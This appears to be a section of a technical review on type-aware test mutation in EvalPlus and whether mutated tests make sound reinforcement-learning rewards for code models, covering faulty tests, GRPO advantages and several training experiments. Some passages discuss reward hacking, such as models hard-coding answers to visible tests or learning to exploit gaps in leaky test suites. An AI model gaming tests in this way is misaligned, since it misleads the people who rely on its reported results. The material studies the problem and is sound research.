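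*Zest*, a fuzzer for Java programs, uses this method together with feedback about which code each input runs. *Generator-Based Fuzzers with Type-Based Targeted Mutation* (Hussein, McCamant and Whalen, 2024) describes a remaining weakness. Its example program selects image files by the year they were last changed. An image of 100 by 100 pixels takes 30,000 random choices to generate, while the file's name and dates take about 30. If every choice is equally likely to change, fewer than one mutation in a thousand affects the part that decides which code runs.

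Their remedy uses types differently from EvalPlus. An analysis of the program finds which types of object influence each untested branch, and the fuzzer then mutates the choices behind objects of those types more often. In the image example, it would concentrate on dates. On seven cloud applications, this covered an average of 16% more branches in the applications' own code, according to the paper's abstract, with statistically significant gains in four of the seven. The method requires a generator for each type of input and an analysis of the program. Covering more branches also doesn't necessarily make more wrong programs fail.

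### Where type rules are enough

According to Richter and Wehrheim, 72 of the 164 tasks in HumanEval+ (44%) put no conditions on their inputs beyond the type, so EvalPlus can mutate those inputs without producing invalid ones.

Type rules also work when a condition is easy to check and mutations often satisfy it. If k must not exceed the length of a list, a one-line contract removes the few invalid inputs, and the rest still cover the boundary where k equals the length. For such a task, a generator adds little except large inputs.

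The main advantage of type rules used to be that one set serves every task. Language models have made task-specific generators, validators and mutators much easier to write. Each new one may contain its own errors, though, so checking them now takes more work than writing them. A set of type rules needs to be checked only once.

A few well-chosen seeds can also make up for some of the limits. EvalPlus's string rules can't deepen the nesting of brackets, but they can easily reduce it. From a seed with ten nested pairs, a single removal can produce a string of any smaller depth.

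## Do mutated tests make sound rewards for training code models?

A faulty test can distort a benchmark score, and a model trained on it also learns from the error. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, receives a score called a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. For code, the reward is usually 1 if the program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.

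### From test results to a training signal

GRPO and DAPO, two widely used training algorithms, compare programs that the model wrote for the same task. The advantage of program i depends on its own reward Rᵢ and on the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and programs with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight programs pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two passing programs then have an advantage of +1.73, and the other six have −0.58.

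If one of the two passing programs is wrong, it gets the same +1.73 as the correct one, so training reinforces its fault or shortcut. A correct program that a faulty test rejects gets −0.58, like the wrong ones, and the model becomes less likely to write it again. If all eight programs fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task.

### When extra tests reject correct programs

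Extra tests catch more wrong programs, but each faulty one adds a chance of rejecting a correct program.

Suppose that 0.1% of the tests are invalid and that a correct program disagrees with the reference solution on half of those. If the tests are independent, the program passes 1,000 of them with probability

$$(1-0.001\cdot 0.5)^{1000}\approx 61\%$$

The table compares this program with one that gives a wrong output on 1% of inputs.

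| Tests | Correct program passes | Program with a 1% fault passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.5% | 90% |
| 100 | 95% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | practically 0 |

In this example, a suite of about 310 tests best separates the two programs. The correct program passes it 85% of the time and the faulty one 4%. If a smaller share of the tests were invalid, the best suite size would be larger.

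The wrongful rejections would be spread unevenly over tasks. With 1,000 tests per task, about 37% of tasks would have no invalid test, so every correct program would pass. Another 37% would have exactly one invalid test, which would reject the same half of correct programs every time.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) contrasts such persistent errors with random noise. Zhang cites an experiment by Plesner and colleagues in which randomly flipping up to 15% of the rewards did little harm, because random errors average out over many attempts. But a gap in the tests rewards the same wrong program every time, and a faulty test penalises the same correct one.

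The worst case is a wrong reference solution. If HumanEval's original date checker supplied the expected outputs, training would reward programs that repeat its bracket error and penalise correct ones.

### The CodeContests+ training experiment

Wang and colleagues replaced the mutated tests in CodeContests with generated and validated ones, and compared the two sets as rewards. They first trained Qwen2.5-32B on examples of written-out reasoning, then trained it with DAPO in separate runs, one with the mutated tests and one with the new ones. A program scored +1 if it passed every test and −1 otherwise, which gives the same advantages as scores of 1 and 0.

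They measured the results on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, and averaged over 15 answers per problem.

| LiveCodeBench problems | Mutated tests | Generated and validated tests | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.8% | 96.5% | 0.7 |
| Medium | 78.6% | 81.2% | 2.6 |
| Hard | 32.9% | 34.0% | 1.1 |

The new tests did better at every level, but the differences are small given how many correct programs the mutated tests reject. The advantage formula may explain why. Tests that reject every program for a task produce no training signal, so they waste computing time but don't mistrain the model.

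The design also leaves some doubt about the cause. Wang and colleagues say they used the same problems for both datasets, but they appear to have chosen problems on which the new tests accept at least 90% of correct programs and reject at least 90% of wrong ones. They set no such condition for the mutated tests, so the selection favours the new tests. The new dataset also has checkers for problems with several right answers, and they don't say whether the model trained on mutated tests had these too. They report no margins of error. Averaging over 15 answers reduces the noise in measuring one trained model, but scores can also vary between training runs on identical data.

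The experiment did not test EvalPlus's method either, since CodeContests mutated its inputs without contracts.

### MBPP+ tests as rewards

Zhang's experiment comes closer, because it used EvalPlus's own tests. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks with GRPO, taking the reward either from MBPP's base tests, about three per task, or only from the tests that EvalPlus had added, about 105 per task. Everything else was the same, and Zhang ran each version five times for 400 training steps. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance, including a margin of 1.5 percentage points below which a difference would count as harmless.

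The trained models then attempted 128 other MBPP tasks and the 164 HumanEval tasks, scored with EvalPlus's added tests. Both versions improved on the untrained model, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval. The models trained with the added tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the other version, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74.

The rewards during training differed much more. The version with base tests collected 8.37 points more reward, but this gain was not visible on new tasks. The base tests inflated the training reward, though they did not make the trained model much worse.

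The wrong rewards did little harm. Zhang concludes that the base tests let through errors the models already made, but that training did not teach the models to exploit the gaps in the tests. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. The share of rewarded programs that failed the added tests stayed flat during training, and it did not grow in longer runs of 800 steps with two other models. When correct and wrong programs for a task both pass, they have the same advantage, so training does not push the model from one towards the other.

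This finding may not hold for larger models. All the models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were short. A stronger model with more training might find gaps in the tests that these models did not. Five runs per version also can't reliably detect a difference below 1.5 points.

### Errors in the MBPP+ rewards

Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded programs from the main experiment that passed MBPP's base tests but failed the added ones. Only 48% were definitely wrong, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%. Most of the others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, unclear task descriptions or time limits. The added tests therefore caught real errors that the base tests missed, but they would also have penalised many acceptable programs.

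Task 806 asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference solution overwrites the stored maximum each time a run ends, even if the new run is shorter, so it returns 0 instead of 1 for "Aaa". Of the 102 added tests, 48 expect an output that a correct program doesn't produce, so a correct program never earns the reward.

Task 267 in MBPP+ takes an integer, but three of its inputs are 1000000.0, 1e7 and 1e8, which Python treats as floats. Many correct programs crash on them. Type-aware mutation keeps a number's type and changes its value by 1, so these faulty tests probably came from the seed inputs rather than from mutation.

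Task 771 is to check whether the brackets in an expression are balanced. One test uses an empty string, and the description doesn't specify whether that counts as balanced. Of the 81 programs examined, 60 failed only this test.

The same kinds of error affect the tests used to evaluate the trained models. If training with the added tests led a model to follow a reference solution's odd conventions, that could appear as an improvement on tests from the same source.

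### Stronger tests for larger tasks

Experiments with larger tasks or larger models found clearer benefits from better tests, although none of the new tests came from type-aware mutation. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to fix problems in existing software. Each task has a written problem report, tests, and an official fix. For 17,861 tasks whose tests distinguished the faulty software from the fixed version, they had a language model write plausible but wrong fixes and run the tests on them. On 5,351 of these tasks (30%), a wrong fix earned the full reward.

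They then strengthened the tests for such tasks and trained a model on those tasks. The model did better on new tasks but seemed to master fewer of the training tasks. As in Zhang's experiment, a higher training reward did not mean a better model.

*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares five sources of tests for training Qwen3-32B on contest problems. The paper's method, RobustTests, prompts a language model with several nearly correct programs to generate inputs that make them fail. RobustTests then groups the tests by which faulty programs they detect and picks tests from different groups.

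| Source of the tests | LiveCodeBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Written directly by a language model | 65.75% |
| HardTests, by He and colleagues | 65.25% |
| CodeContests+ | 65.41% |
| CodeContests-O | 66.21% |
| RobustTests | 68.39% |

The first four results are within one point of each other, and the differences could easily be noise. Tests from validated generators did no better here than tests that a model wrote directly, so more accurate grading doesn't guarantee better training. Choosing tests with different failures seemed to help. Without that step, and with the ordinary kind of reward, the score was 66.82%, compared with 67.84% with it. A suite of mutated near-copies would probably benefit from the same selection.

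RobustTests also gives partial credit to reduce the effect of faulty tests. A program scores 1.1 if it passes every test, −0.1 if it passes none, and otherwise a tenth of the share it passes. A correct program that fails one of 200 tests therefore scores 0.0995, only slightly more than the 0.05 for passing half. But when no program in the group passes every test, GRPO magnifies this difference because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which is also small. If the other seven programs each pass half the tests, the correct program gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it alone had passed every test. With the usual reward, its advantage would be 0. Partial credit raised the LiveCodeBench score from 67.84% to 68.39%.

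### Training pipelines related to EvalPlus

Jiawei Liu and Lingming Zhang, two of EvalPlus's four authors, later published *Code-R1* (2025), a training pipeline they used to train a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters using GRPO. One version was trained on 2,000 problems from the practice site LeetCode, whose tests they consider generally reliable. Another added 10,000 problems that they had selected from a collection of 26,000 and checked.

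| Model | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.0% | 80.5% | 66.7% |
| After training on 2,000 problems | 28.6% | 84.8% | 70.1% |
| After training on 12,000 problems | 29.7% | 83.5% | 74.3% |

The gains show that checked tests can make useful rewards, but there is no version trained on unchecked tests to show how much the checking contributed. EvalPlus's extended tests measured the results, but the pipeline's description doesn't mention type-aware mutation as a source of rewards.

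*CodeReasoner* (2025) and *ExecVerify* (2026) use type-aware mutation for a different task, training models to work out what happens when a given program runs on a given input. *CodeReasoner* extends EvalPlus's mutation rules to make the exercises harder, while *ExecVerify* has a language model rewrite the inputs according to similar guidelines. Mutation suits this task better than grading code, because the right answer is whatever the program does when run, even if it has a bug. The success of such training is therefore weak evidence about mutated tests as rewards for writing code.

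Some training sets get large test suites without mutation. In *LeetCodeDataset*, Xia, Shen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly prompted a language model for simple and then more complex inputs, and collected more than 100 per problem for 2,869 problems. They suggest using these tests as rewards, but their experiment used them only to select correct solutions for a model to imitate.

We still lack a decisive test of type-aware mutation itself, which would require training the same model on the same problems, once with seed inputs alone and once with seeds plus mutated inputs, using the same contracts and reference solutions. Even Zhang's result can't separate the effects of seed and mutated inputs, because the added tests contain both.

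### Choosing and checking tests for training

Keeping the extended tests out of the prompt is safer, because a model that sees them can hard-code the answers and earn the full reward. Kiele and colleagues found that models far more often write faulty programs that pass the base tests when they can see those tests. Hidden tests can still miss errors, though, so a wrong program that happens to pass still earns the reward.

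The added tests should also supplement the base tests instead of replacing them. In Zhang's runs with only the added tests, 1.4% of the rewarded programs failed a base test.

Speed matters more in training than in a single evaluation. If a training step samples eight programs for each of 256 problems, running 764 tests on each program takes about 1.6 million runs, compared with 33,000 for a reduced suite of 16 tests. With a reward of 1 or 0, grading can stop at the first failed test, which skips most of the test runs on bad programs, but a reward that gives partial credit requires running every test.

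*Klear-CodeTest* trained with 16 randomly selected tests per problem, once from its own suite and once from the existing public tests. Its own tests led to more sustained gains on medium and hard problems. Test quality can therefore matter even with only 16 tests per problem, but the experiment doesn't show how much the remaining tests would have added.

A fixed reduced suite has the same gaps at every training step. Drawing a new random subset at each step would make the errors less persistent. If one of 764 tests is faulty, it appears in a subset of 16 only 2% of the time, so a correct program that fails it would usually still earn the reward. A wrong program that fails 10% of the tests would pass 16 random ones 19% of the time, and one that fails 1% would pass 85% of the time. Random subsets are therefore a poor choice when few tests catch the bugs that matter.

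A check before training can find many of the problem tasks. For each task, Zhang sampled 16 programs from the untrained model and, among those that passed the base tests, calculated the share that failed the added tests. This share predicted on which tasks the base tests would later reward such programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half of these cases. For some of the 18, it is the added tests that need repair.

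Tests that many strong solutions fail deserve a closer look for the same reason, but deleting them automatically would be a mistake. Zhang found that separate training runs can all adopt the same wrong convention, and the resulting failures look just like those caused by a faulty test. Someone has to compare the test with the task description, and sometimes it's the description that needs fixing. In *Arctic-SWE*, 1,233 tasks had tests that required something the problem report didn't mention, and a language model rewrote the reports to include it.
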